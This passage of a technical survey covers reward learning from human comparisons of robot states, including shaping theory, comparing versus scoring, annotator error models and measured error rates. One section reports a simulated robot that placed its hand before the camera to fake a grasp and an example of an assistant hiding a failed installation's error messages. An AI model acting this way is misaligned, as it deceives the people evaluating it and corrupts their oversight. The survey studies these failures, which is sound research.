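**As a shaping term.** The agent keeps its sparse reward for reaching the goal and receives an extra payment for changes in closeness. This is the potential-based bonus of Ng and colleagues, γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state), with the closeness score as the potential Φ. Written out over an episode, the discounted bonuses are

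(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + …

Every potential after the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. If the potential is 0 at the end of the episode, the sum is −Φ₀. This depends only on where the agent started, so it changes the total reward of every policy by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies the same.

For the arm beside the target, Φ is 0.9. Each step of hovering earns 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.045, which adds up to −0.9. Finishing earns the task reward of 1 plus a bonus of 0 − 0.9, or 0.1 in total. Finishing is therefore better by exactly 1, as it was with the sparse reward alone. A wrong potential also leaves this difference unchanged, though it may slow learning.

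Ng and colleagues showed that the ideal potential is the optimal value function, because the agent then needs to look only one step ahead to find the best action. A distance learned from state comparisons approximates that function up to an unknown scale, so it is much better suited to being a potential than a reward. Wiewiora (2003) proved that, for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as starting the agent's value estimates at the potential, so the labels give the agent initial estimates that it can correct through experience.

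With Φ = −d, the bonus is d(current state) − γd(next state). *State Representation Learning for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses this formula with a learned estimate of the fewest actions to the goal. The arbitrary constant in d can no longer change the best policy, but it affects early learning. With γ = 0.95, an agent that stands still at a distance of 10 receives 10 − 9.5 = 0.5 at every step, which could encourage an untrained agent to stay put. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that shifting the potential by a suitable constant makes shaping more effective. It also notes that the bonus can have the wrong sign when neighbouring states have similar potentials. For example, a step forward from a potential of 0.80 to 0.82 earns 0.95 × 0.82 − 0.80 = −0.021.

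*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) compared shaping with direct reward, using a small vision-language model in place of human annotators. The vision-language model received two images and a description of the goal, and its answers were used to train a Bradley-Terry model. For shaping, Müller and Kudenko mapped the Bradley-Terry model's output to a potential between 0 and 0.9, so that reaching the goal would still give some reward after the bonus. The direct-reward method added the learned score itself to the sparse reward.

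On two simulated robot tasks, opening a window and opening a microwave, the methods did about equally well. On three others (pressing a button, turning on a burner and flipping a light switch), the direct reward interfered with learning, while shaping improved on the sparse reward. Episodes had a fixed length, so the difference can't be due to agents avoiding the end of an episode. Müller and Kudenko attribute it to wrong labels, which created incentives for the wrong behaviour. They ran each method only five times per task, but the result matches the theory.

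Shaping requires a separate reward for success. Without one, the bonuses add up to the same total for every policy, so the agent has nothing to maximise. Someone must therefore build a detector for the finished task, which is easy in a simulator but can be hard in a real kitchen.

HuGE and GEAR use the estimate only to select goals, which determine where the agent explores. The arm may return to the position beside the target many times, but it gets no reward for staying there. The unknown constant has no effect, because adding 10 to every distance doesn't change which state is chosen. The agent can learn without a success detector, but it must be able to get back to the chosen state, or near enough to it, before it can explore further.

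## Why comparisons suit people without training, and what they leave out

HuGE and GEAR got most of their human labels from volunteers and paid web workers. Researchers tend to ask such people for comparisons because they expect comparing to be easier than scoring, demonstrating or correcting. There is good evidence that comparing is more accurate than scoring, but weaker evidence that it is quick and easy.

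### Comparing and scoring

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 workers per task. Half the questions tested general knowledge, such as the distance between two American cities. Workers were randomly assigned either to estimate a number for each item or to say which of two items had the larger number. To make the results comparable, Shah and colleagues converted the estimates into comparisons. If a worker guessed 34 for one person's age and 41 for the next, that counted as judging the second person older. A tie counted as half an error.

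| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
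| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

Search results and taglines have no true answer, so for those two tasks the percentages show how often workers disagreed with each other.

Comparing gave fewer errors than scoring in all seven tasks. If people compared two items by silently scoring both, the error rates should have been about the same, so Shah and colleagues conclude that people do something else. They cite *Absolute identification by relative judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005), which argues that people place even a single item on a scale by judging it relative to others.

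The time saving is less certain. The times are for whole tasks, and showing items in pairs can halve the number of answers. If it did here, each comparison of piano notes took about as long as scoring one note, and each comparison of taglines took longer than scoring one tagline.

A score can also carry more information than a comparison, so it may be worth having even if it is noisier. Shah and colleagues assume that every item has a true quality. A score is that quality plus random noise of standard deviation σ_c. A comparison shows which of two qualities is larger after noise of standard deviation σ_o has disturbed the difference. With n answers spread evenly over d items, the best method has a worst-case squared error per item of

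scores: dσ_c²/n

comparisons: between 0.0008κ · dσ_o²/n and (5/κ²) · dσ_o²/n

Here κ is at most 1/4, and it shrinks as the range of qualities grows relative to the noise. Both errors fall in the same way as n rises, so the choice between scores and comparisons depends on the noise and the range of qualities, not on the number of items or answers. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) reaches the same conclusion. Scores have the smaller error when their noise is low enough, but the bounds are too loose to locate the threshold. Even with κ at 1/4, the bounds guarantee a smaller error for comparisons only if scores are about nine times as noisy, and for scores only if their noise is below about a seventieth of the noise in comparisons.

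Shah and colleagues repeatedly drew five workers from the comparison and scoring versions of each task and estimated the true values from their answers. For distances between cities, comparisons gave about half the squared error of scores (0.168 against 0.330). For spelling mistakes, where the two versions had similar error rates, scores gave slightly lower squared error (0.350 against 0.358), but comparisons ordered the items better, with a rank correlation of 0.28 against 0.13, where 1 is a perfect order. A goal selector depends mostly on the order of the states, so this result favours comparisons. Shah and colleagues advise trying both formats on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise.

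Scoring robot behaviour may also be easier than its critics assume. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated clips of simulated robots and generally didn't find it difficult. Reward models trained on their ratings did almost as well as those trained on simulated ratings. The study didn't ask them to compare clips, so it can't show that ratings work better than comparisons, only that they are workable.

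### No common scale, but a common goal

Scores from different people are hard to pool. Suppose one annotator gives two pictures of the kitchen 7 and 8, and another gives the same pictures 3 and 5. If the program has only the first annotator's score for the first picture and the second annotator's score for the second, it ranks the first picture higher, although both annotators think the second is better. If asked to compare the pictures, both would choose the second. Shah and colleagues add that one person's standards can drift over time.

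However, annotators still have to agree on what counts as progress. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) tested how much it helps to tell people what to look for. Twelve people compared movements of a simulated robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. All knew the four aims: keep the cup upright, stay close to the table, keep away from a laptop, and keep away from a person. In half the conditions, a message also named the aim the program was uncertain about and asked people to focus on it. With the message, the learned reward was significantly better after ten answers per task, and people found the questions easier and reported a lower workload.

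One participant wasn't sure how much weight to give the named aim relative to the others. A related problem occurred in the simulations, where progress could stall or reverse when every answer concerned a single aim, because the answers contained no information about how to balance the aims.

### Seconds and cents per answer

The 109 volunteers for the kitchen task from Torne and colleagues were unpaid acquaintances of the research team. They took less than two minutes on average to answer 30 questions, or under 4 seconds per answer, and spent less than four hours in total.

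Balsells and colleagues paid workers $0.50 to answer 12 questions, which took about two minutes. That is 10 seconds and about 4.2 cents per answer, or $15 an hour. Four of the questions were checks with known answers, so each useful answer cost at least 6.25 cents. In one simulated experiment, 66 accepted workers produced 445 labels, which comes to 7.4 cents per label at $0.50 per worker. At the same hourly wage, a 4-second answer would cost 1.7 cents.

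Still pictures may not be the reason these answers were quick. Khorasani and colleagues remark that a single frame can be easier to judge than a full video, but their own labels compare two actions. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to compare two clips, about as long as volunteers took to compare two pictures. With short clips, the contractors needed a while just to understand the situation, and the time grew in proportion to the length only for longer clips. A still picture saves viewing time but not the time needed to understand the scene. In Atari games, longer clips were often easier to compare because they gave more context.

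Comparisons become slow when each option takes a long time to watch. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked ten adults with partial or complete paralysis how fast an assistive robot should move, how close it should come and how often it should notify them. The participants watched videos and gave their preferences in three formats. A questionnaire took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average, and free comments by speech or text took 6 minutes 16 seconds. In the comparison format, participants got through about 41 of the 153 pairs before a 30-minute limit, or one every 44 seconds. They also reported a heavier workload with comparisons than with free comments.

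That is a poor result for comparisons, but the task put them at a disadvantage. People can say directly how fast they want a robot to move, whereas few could say how many steps a robot arm has left. A goal selector also doesn't need an answer for every pair.

Besides speed, a still picture hides force and manner. An open cabinet door looks the same whether the arm eased it open or wrenched it. People care about such things when they can see them. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with each clip's total reward shown above it as a tiebreaker. When the higher-scoring clip looked clumsy or indirect, most preferred the other one. In HuGE, nobody judges the movements that the policy imitates. Balsells and colleagues acknowledge that exploration on a real robot can be unsafe, and an annotator comparing two still pictures has little chance to object to it.

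### Recognising progress without knowing the route

Comparing two states only requires a person to recognise which is closer to the goal, while giving a demonstration requires them to control the robot. Balsells and colleagues tested whether expertise matters by training GEAR on a simulated four-room floor with labels from four sources: the 66 web workers, 29 people at their institution mostly working in computer science and robotics, one acquaintance without a technical background, and one expert who knew the algorithm. They found that labels from non-experts did not make the agent worse. But reading a floor plan takes no expertise in robotics, so the result may not carry over to tasks that require special knowledge.

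Progress is harder to recognise when the route to the goal passes through states that look worse. In the Towers of Hanoi, a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. With three disks, the fastest solution takes seven moves. The first move puts the smallest disk on the target peg, but the third takes it off again to make room for the largest. An annotator who counts disks on the target peg will choose the state after the first move, which is six moves from the goal, over the state after the third, which is four moves away. To answer correctly, the annotator has to know how to solve the puzzle, and comparisons were supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

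### Answers that arrive late

A label stays valid for hours because which of two states is closer to the goal doesn't depend on what the agent has learned since it visited them. Torne and colleagues let volunteers in 13 countries answer at any time of day. When their real robot learned to draw, one annotator gave 150 labels in six hours, or one every 2.4 minutes. When it learned to pick up socks and put them down, one annotator gave about 130 labels in 20 hours of training according to the main text, or 30 according to the appendix. At 4 seconds each, those labels amount to less than nine minutes of judging. GEAR's navigation robot received 453 labels from 40 people over eight hours.

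In the four rooms, Torne and colleagues asked for labels after every 1, 15, 100 or 500 episodes. When they asked less often, the agent needed fewer labels to succeed but had to take more steps. They suggest asking often on a real robot, where the robot's time is usually the bottleneck, and less often in simulation.

Clip comparisons can arrive late too. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), people labelled clips about every six hours, and the agent took around 1.2 million steps in that time. The delay is riskier with clip comparisons because the agent spends those hours maximising an out-of-date reward. Christiano and colleagues found that people need to give feedback throughout training, not just at the start. An out-of-date goal selector does less harm. It sends the agent to explore from states that are no longer the most promising.

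Collecting labels from many people also did no visible harm. The 109 volunteers' labels produced better results in the kitchen than labels from four annotators, although the volunteers supplied 60% more labels.

### At most one bit per answer

A choice between two states carries at most one bit of information, which Balsells and colleagues list as a limitation of GEAR. A score from 1 to 100 could in principle carry 6.6 bits, and two scores also show how strongly a person prefers one state to the other, which a comparison leaves out.

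Most answers carry less than one bit. Suppose the program has no idea which of two states is closer, and the annotator picks the right one with probability p. The answer is then worth 1 − H(p) bits, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An annotator who is right 95% of the time provides 0.71 bits of information per answer. At 73% accuracy, which corresponds to a gap of 1 in the Bradley-Terry model, each answer provides 0.16 bits, and at 60% only 0.03. If the states are tied, a forced choice is a guess and provides no information.

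Obvious pairs also add little information, because the program could have predicted the answer. If it already gives one answer a 99% probability, even a perfect annotator adds only 0.08 bits on average. The most useful pairs are hard for the program to predict but easy for the person to judge. Merker and colleagues choose their questions with a measure of this kind.

Each answer gives at most one bit of information, so putting 1,000 states in order takes at least log₂(1000!) ≈ 8,530 perfect answers, more than three times as many as HuGE's volunteers gave for the kitchen. HuGE needs fewer because its network generalises between similar states, and because it only has to find promising states, not rank them all.

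In large enough numbers, comparisons can reveal more than demonstrations. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves this for the idealised case where people make no mistakes. A demonstration implies that one path is at least as good as any other from the same starting point, whereas a comparison can also relate paths that start in different places. A complete set of comparisons therefore rules out more possible reward functions. The theorem does not cover how many answers this requires, and a person may prefer giving one demonstration to answering hundreds of questions.

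### Experiments across feedback types

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of feedback on ten simulated tasks, mostly robot locomotion and driving. Programs generated all the feedback. The six kinds were ratings from 1 to 10, clip comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, scores for groups of similar situations and actions, and comparisons between two such groups. For each kind, Metz and colleagues trained reward models on about 10,000 items and then trained agents on the learned rewards.

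Without errors, other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons between clips, and the two kinds based on groups generally did best. Metz and colleagues then added noise to the underlying reward, which mainly flipped comparisons between clips of similar quality. The noise moved the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons further from the true reward than those learned from group scores. But a closer match to the true reward did not reliably produce a better agent, and moderate noise sometimes helped.

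The experiment fairly compares what each kind of feedback contains, but not how much time and effort people need to provide it. At 4 seconds each, 10,000 comparisons would take a person about 11 hours. Demonstrating 10,000 stretches of expert behaviour would take far longer. Metz and colleagues also admit that scores for groups of situations are hard to collect from people.

Merker and colleagues gave a standard workload questionnaire to their 12 participants and compared the results with those of 12 people from an earlier study, who had corrected a robot by moving its arm by hand. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for moving the arm. Overall workload was 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for moving the arm, a difference that could be due to chance in groups this small. Excluding physical demand, the averages were 20.1 and 22.7, so comparing movements was clearly less physically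 demanding but may have taken nearly as much mental effort.

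## How wrong answers arise

Whether an answer counts as wrong depends on the standard it is checked against. The strictest standard is a known distance to the goal. In the four rooms, a program can compute the shortest route around the walls from any position, so every pair has a right answer. For most tasks nobody can compute this distance, so researchers check answers against a programmed reward, an expert's answers or other annotators' answers.

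### When the annotator is right and the program is wrong

Balsells and colleagues wrote a simulated annotator for each of their tasks. In the four rooms and in a simulated home, it measures the distance to the goal around obstacles, but for a real wheeled robot in a furnished living room, it uses straight-line distance. If one picture shows the robot 1 metre from the goal but behind a couch, so that it would have to drive 4 metres, and another shows it 2 metres away with clear floor ahead, the second is closer by driving distance, but the program picks the first. An annotator who ignored the furniture would always agree with the program. People supplied the labels when the real robot learned, so the straight-line measure probably did no harm there, but a study that graded people against such a program would mark some correct answers wrong because the annotators had accounted for the furniture.

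People may also disagree with a programmed reward because they noticed something it leaves out. In the racing game Enduro, Christiano and colleagues found that annotators favoured any progress towards passing another car, while the game's score counts only the pass. The agent trained on people's answers played better than the one trained on the score. In the kitchen task, the robot learned better from the volunteers' labels than from the simulated annotator's. Torne and colleagues suggest that people's answers contained more information than the researchers' simple score.

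An expert is a better standard when the right answer depends on something an outsider can't see, such as whether a gripper can hold a handle from a certain side. But experts misjudge close calls too. Papers don't always distinguish expert labels from scripted ones. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses "ground truth" for both.

Disagreement among annotators is the easiest of these to measure, since it doesn't require knowing the right answer, but it is hard to interpret. If two people err independently, each with probability e, they disagree on a share 2e(1 − e) of the pairs. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) gives 25% as a realistic disagreement rate, a figure from research on language models. This corresponds to an error rate of about 15% under the formula. But if both people misread the floor plan in the same way, they give the same wrong answers and never disagree.

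### Slips, close calls and misread instructions

An annotator who can tell which state is closer to the goal may still press the wrong button or click without looking. Such slips are as likely on an obvious pair as on a hard one. Christiano and colleagues allowed for them by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those answers would be right by luck, so the assumption implies an error rate of about 5% on even the clearest pairs.

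Even annotators who are trying make mistakes when they can't see the difference between two options. *S-EPOA* (2024) showed people pairs of clips and found that their choices matched the programmed reward less often as the difference in reward between the clips shrank. *CLARIFY* (2025) describes the same difficulty with very similar clips and tries to select clearer pairs. *S-EPOA* notes that these errors can be especially common when a program chooses the pairs it expects to learn the most from.

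Two states can look alike but be at very different distances from the goal. In the four rooms, positions on either side of the wall below the goal are a few pixels apart, yet an agent at one of them still has the whole route ahead of it. Two positions in opposite corners of the same room may look quite different and be equally far from the goal. An annotator may get either pair wrong, but only a mistake on the first pair misplaces a state by a long way.

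Misread instructions do more damage than slips because they reverse even the clearest answers. In GEAR, for example, the target in the question changes whenever the robot turns back towards its start. A worker who misses the change keeps choosing the state closer to the old target. This worker gives the wrong answer more reliably when the two states are farther apart.

Detailed instructions can reduce the risk of wrong answers, but they also give people more to misread. For a simulated one-legged robot, Christiano and colleagues told contractors to judge first by movement to the right and to use height only to break ties. An annotator who skimmed these instructions and rewarded height would favour a robot that jumps on the spot.

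### Walls and hidden steps

People who judge by straight-line distance make the same mistake wherever an obstacle blocks the direct way. People who write programmed rewards can make it too. In one of Torne and colleagues' tasks, a robot arm pushes a puck past two walls. The score adds the distance between the arm and the puck to the distance between the puck and the goal, and ignores the walls. If those are straight-line distances, as they appear to be, a puck pressed against the wrong side of a wall can score better than one on its way round. The score also ignores which side of the puck the arm is on, although an arm between the puck and the goal has to move round the puck before it can push the puck toward the goal.

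An order constraint causes a similar problem when the annotator doesn't know about it or forgets it. In another task from Torne and colleagues, a robot must stack three blocks at a fixed spot, with red at the bottom, then green, then blue. Suppose one picture shows green and blue stacked at the right spot with red lying to the side, and another shows only red in place. The first looks two-thirds finished, but it is five moves from the goal because the robot must take both blocks off and then place all three. The second is two moves away, and even the untouched table is only three moves away.

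### What the camera hides

People sometimes choose the wrong state because the picture doesn't show which one is closer to the goal. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects from people's comparisons of video clips. Instead, it put its hand between the camera and the object, so that the robot only appeared to be grasping it. The annotators saw the scene from one viewpoint and couldn't tell how far the hand was from the object. OpenAI solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. A still picture would have given the annotators even less information than the video did.

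Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a general model of feedback from people who see only part of the state. The annotator receives an observation, forms a belief about which situations could have produced it, and judges by the average value of those situations. (The model concerns whole sequences of states, but it works the same way for one.)

Suppose a real grasp is worth 1, a hand hovering in front of the object is worth 0, and the two look identical to the camera. An annotator who believes that 70% of such pictures show a real grasp will value both at 0.7. Lang and colleagues define two errors:

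overestimation = max(0, judged value − true value)

underestimation = max(0, true value − judged value)

The hovering hand has an overestimation error of 0.7, and the real grasp has an underestimation error of 0.3. Suppose a third picture clearly shows the hand half closed beside the object, a state worth 0.2. The annotator will tend to prefer the hovering hand to this third state, although the hovering hand is worth less. Attention and good faith don't prevent this wrong answer, because the annotator has reasoned correctly from a mistaken belief.

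The annotator's belief would be right on average if they knew exactly how the robot behaves, including how often it fakes a grasp. Lang and colleagues consider that unrealistic, and how often it does so also changes as the robot learns. In a similar example of theirs, a software assistant suppresses the error message from a failed installation, so the user sees a clean log and can't tell whether anything went wrong.

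Vision-language models that stand in for people can make all of these mistakes and some of their own. Müller and Kudenko showed such a model each pair of pictures in both orders, so it should have picked the second picture half the time. In four robot tasks, it picked the second picture at least 80% of the time. If it made a choice every time, it must have picked the second picture in both orders for at least 60% of the pairs. One of the two answers for each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 30% of the labels were wrong because of position alone.

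### Random flips and near ties

Researchers study the effect of wrong answers with simulated annotators, which let them control the type and amount of error. The simplest error is the *random flip*, in which the program works out the right answer and reverses it with the same probability ε for every pair. Cheng and colleagues call ε the error rate. They used random flips in their experiments because earlier tests had found them especially harmful, and they reasoned that a method that copes with flips could be adapted to easier cases. Random flips are a good model of slips but not of the other errors described above.

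A model of *near-tie errors* has to make mistakes likelier as the gap between the two states shrinks. Suppose the annotator estimates each state's distance to the goal with an independent Gaussian error of standard deviation s. The variances add, so the error in the difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of s√2. If the true gap is d, the annotator picks the wrong state with probability

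P(wrong) = Φ(−d / (s√2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The annotator is wrong 50% of the time when the gap is zero, 24% when it equals s, 8% when it is twice s and 2% when it is three times s.

Torne and colleagues used this kind of noise in the four rooms, adding Gaussian noise to the distances that the simulated annotator compares. In one test they set the noise to 1. If that is the standard deviation, the annotator is wrong 36% of the time when comparing the centres of neighbouring rooms, which are about 0.5 apart, and 13% of the time when comparing the starting position with the goal, which is 1.6 away.

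The Bradley-Terry model already expects near-tie errors. It gives a 27% chance of error at a gap of 1 and 0.7% at a gap of 5. A Gaussian model with the same error at a gap of 1 gives 0.1% at a gap of 5. Both therefore treat a mistake on a very clear pair as almost impossible, which is why Christiano and colleagues added the constant chance of a random answer. Near-tie errors and flips combine as

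P(wrong) = ε + (1 − 2ε) · Φ(−d / (s√2))

With ε at 5%, the error rate at a gap of 2s rises from 8% to 12%, and it never falls below 5%, however wide the gap. Under the formula, an annotator's error rate also depends on which pairs they compare, so the same person will look careless on close calls and nearly perfect on obvious pairs.

An annotator who ignores the couch makes a *systematic error*, which neither part of the formula describes. Such errors are easier to model by giving the simulated annotator the wrong distance. In the living room example, the robot behind the couch is 1 metre closer to the goal in a straight line. An annotator who judges by straight lines with an error s of 0.5 metres will wrongly pick that picture 92% of the time, and would do so even more often if s were smaller.

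### B-Pref's simulated annotators

Researchers who study clip comparisons often use the simulated annotators from *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a set of standard tests for preference-based reinforcement learning. Each annotator starts from the programmed reward summed over each clip. One, the oracle, always picks the clip with the larger total, and each of the other five departs from this rule in one way.

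| Annotator | What it does with two clips | With two single states |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Picks the clip with the larger total reward | Works with distance in place of reward |
| Stoc | Picks at random, favouring the larger total according to the Bradley-Terry model | Works, and produces near-tie errors |
| Mistake | Reverses the oracle's answer 10% of the time | Works unchanged |
| Myopic | Gives less weight to rewards early in the clip | Has no effect |
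| Skip | Gives no answer if both totals are below a threshold | Works, but discards pairs of early failures |
| Equal | Gives each clip half a vote if the totals are close | Works if the program accepts ties |

Stoc multiplies the difference in total reward by a constant β before applying the Bradley-Terry formula. Lee and colleagues set β to 1. A very large β makes Stoc answer like the oracle, and a β of 0 makes both answers equally likely. Stoc's error rate also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward in a task has the same effect as doubling β, so it makes the same annotator more accurate.

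Myopic represents a person who mostly remembers the end of a clip. It multiplies each reward by 0.9 for every step between that reward and the end of the clip, so a reward ten steps before the end counts for about a third of its value. When the comparison is between single states, there are no earlier steps to forget, so Myopic gives the same answers as the oracle. Someone comparing two pictures may still make mistakes because they are tired or distracted, but Myopic doesn't model those mistakes.

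Skip is a poor fit for state comparisons because nearly every state is far from the goal at the start of training, so Skip would discard the comparisons that the agent needs most. Lee and colleagues at one point describe it as skipping similar clips, but their algorithm checks only whether both clips scored badly. Torne and colleagues tested something closer to a real "I don't know", with a simulated annotator that gave no answer when the two states' distances from the goal differed by less than a threshold. In the four rooms, a threshold of 0.5 is roughly the same as comparing only which room each state is in.

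Sparse rewards are another problem because they produce ties. Christiano and colleagues note that two Atari clips often both have a reward of zero, so their simulated annotator declares a tie. They add that ties never made up a large majority, because the annotator compared clips rather than individual states. If it compared single states and only the goal gave a reward, almost every pair would be a tie. Such an annotator therefore needs the distance to the goal, or some other score that varies before the goal is reached.

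Lee and colleagues introduced one fault at a time to isolate its effect, and acknowledged that real people may not match any single fault. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) combines all five faults in one annotator, which is probably more realistic but makes it harder to tell which fault caused a bad result.

### Errors that depend on what the clips show

B-Pref's Mistake annotator pays no attention to the content of the clips. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, let the chance of a flip vary with it. They had two situations in mind: clips that are hard to tell apart, and clips that differ in a small but important detail, such as a football that a goal almost hides from the camera. If the oracle prefers clip 1 with probability T, their annotator prefers it with probability

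T(1 − N) + (1 − T)N

where N is the chance of a flip for that particular pair. A constant N gives random flips. When N depends on features of the clips, they call the result *feature-dependent noise*, and they define several forms of it.

*Trajectory similarity noise* makes a label more likely to be flipped the more alike the two clips are. One version sets the flip probability to N = min(1, 1/D²), where D is the distance between the two recordings. Another measures D between compressed descriptions of them produced by a neural network. Taken literally, the formula flips every label when D is below 1. A person who can't tell two clips apart would guess and be right half the time, so a cap of 1/2 would model confusion better. The idea applies directly to single states, with D as the distance between two pictures or two sets of coordinates.

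*Trajectory feature magnitude noise* is based on the idea that jerky movement makes a clip hard to judge. In the experiments, the feature is the force applied at the robot's joints. If Δ is the difference in average force between clip 1 and clip 2, then

N = σ(β · log(1 + |Δ|) · sign(Δ)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The paper prints sin(Δ) but describes a sign function. With β = 1, as in the experiments, the chance of a flip, N, is 50% when the forces are equal, 80% when Δ is 3 and 20% when Δ is −3. Swapping the clips therefore changes N, although Li and colleagues assume elsewhere that it doesn't. This form can't be used for state comparisons, because a still picture doesn't show the force at a joint. A visible feature, such as clutter on the table, could replace force in the formula.

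In *margin-dependent noise*, the program flips the labels of the pairs the reward model is least certain about, which are those with the closest predicted rewards, up to a chosen share such as 20%. For single states, it could rank the pairs by the gap between their estimated distances to the goal. This resembles a near-tie error, but closeness is measured by the reward model's predictions rather than the annotator's perception. The affected pairs change as the reward model learns, and early in training they may include pairs that any person would find easy.

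*Hybrid noise* scores each pair by a weighted average of the reward model's uncertainty and either similarity or force, then reverses the labels of the highest-scoring pairs. The version with similarity can be used for single states.

For *language model noise*, Li and colleagues had vision-language models of three sizes answer the questions, and used no formula. They followed *RL-VLM-F* (2024), which trained reward models on a vision-language model's comparisons of single images, so this form of noise needs no adapting for comparisons of states. In a simple pole-balancing task, most of the wrong answers were about similar images.

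Li and colleagues also built an *adversarial* annotator to defeat methods that discard suspicious labels. It gives the wrong answer on the pairs where the reward model's prediction is closest to that wrong answer, so the false label doesn't stand out. The same method could be used to mislabel single states. However, the annotator has to know the right answers, and no real annotator chooses mistakes this way.

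None of these formulas was fitted to people's actual mistakes. The clip experiment in *S-EPOA* gives some support for similarity noise, because people made more errors as the programmed rewards got closer. Li and colleagues leave it to future studies with people to measure how often non-experts make the other kinds of error.

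## How often non-experts are wrong

The main experiments in which people compared single states are HuGE (Torne and colleagues) and GEAR (Balsells and colleagues). The HuGE paper lists the volunteers' ages, countries and education but not how many of the 2,678 labels were right, and the GEAR paper reports how well the agent learned but not how accurately people answered. Studies of short clips, texts and simple pictures have found rates of error or disagreement from 5% to 60%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers checked the answers against.

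### What GEAR's screening shows

GEAR's missing error rate would be easy to calculate, because the program that simulated an annotator in the four rooms could also have checked people's answers. Balsells and colleagues had 445 labels from web workers, 752 from the 29 people at their institution, 327 from the acquaintance and 341 from the expert. The web workers' labels alone would be enough to estimate an error rate of about 10% to within three percentage points.

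They published a screening result instead. To be accepted, a web worker had to answer all 12 questions and do no worse than one wrong answer and one "I don't know" on the four control questions. Of the 78 workers, 12 (15%) failed to meet these requirements.

This is a share of workers, not of labels, and some of the 12 may only have left a question blank. The control questions were meant to catch workers who had misunderstood the task, so they are weak evidence about errors on close calls. All 78 workers also held Amazon's Masters qualification, which requires a good record on earlier jobs, so careless workers were less likely to take part.

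Even if all 12 failed on the control questions, very different error rates could produce that number. If every worker is equally likely to get any question wrong and never answers "I don't know", a 15% failure rate implies an error rate of about 18%, among accepted and rejected workers alike. If instead most workers never make mistakes and the rest click at random, only about 4% of the accepted labels would be wrong. A random clicker has a 5 in 16 chance of passing by getting at most one of the four questions wrong, so 17 or 18 random clickers among the 78 would produce about 12 failures, and the other five or six would be accepted.

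An error rate depends on whether people may decline to answer. The 66 accepted workers each saw eight questions about the target task, or 528 in all, but produced only 445 labels. Since Balsells and colleagues rejected incomplete responses, the other 83 answers (16%) were presumably "I don't know", even though the floor plan shows every wall. If those workers had been forced to guess, about half of the guesses would have been wrong, adding about eight percentage points to the error rate.

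The same calculation doesn't work for HuGE because its 109 volunteers, who gave 2,678 of a possible 3,270 labels, were free to stop early. They also weren't representative of the public, since 43 of them had a graduate or professional degree.

### Five to ten percent in Atari games

The most useful figure for non-experts comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, where contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning compared clips lasting about 1.7 seconds and had observed mistake rates between 5% and 10%. They were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip and could call two clips equally good or impossible to compare.

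The paper doesn't explain how mistakes were identified. Disagreement with the game's score isn't a reliable sign of one, because people sometimes contradicted the score on purpose. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of exploration and traps, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the score has no penalty for dying. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The paper treats these deliberate disagreements separately from what it calls random mistakes, so the 5% to 10% error rate probably covers only slips and misperceptions. If so, people disagreed with the score more often than that.

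The figure is a reasonable guide to ordinary conditions because the program chose clips at random instead of seeking out difficult pairs, and the contractors had clear instructions about what to judge. People did miss small differences. In Q*bert, where the player scores by colouring tiles, the reward model trained on their answers didn't distinguish between covering one tile and covering two. Errors on near-ties would produce this result, and they do little harm because the two clips are almost equally good.

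### When people contradict the programmed reward

Error rates are much higher when researchers treat a programmed reward as the right answer. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, trained a small drone to fly continuous vertical loops. One person compared pairs of simulated flights and gave 1,000 answers, 76 of them ties. In the other 924 pairs, the person preferred the flight with the higher hand-written reward 561 times (60.7%), compared with about 50% expected from random guessing.

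If the reward is taken as the right answer, this annotator's error rate is 39%. But the annotator also designed the reward, so the cause can't be inexperience or a misunderstanding of the task. Merk and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the reward. It gives points for speed along a circle and deducts them for leaving the plane of the loop and for jerky control commands. People judge the smoothness, timing and overall look of a manoeuvre, which are hard to write as a formula. The reward also depends on the commands sent to the drone, which an observer can't see.

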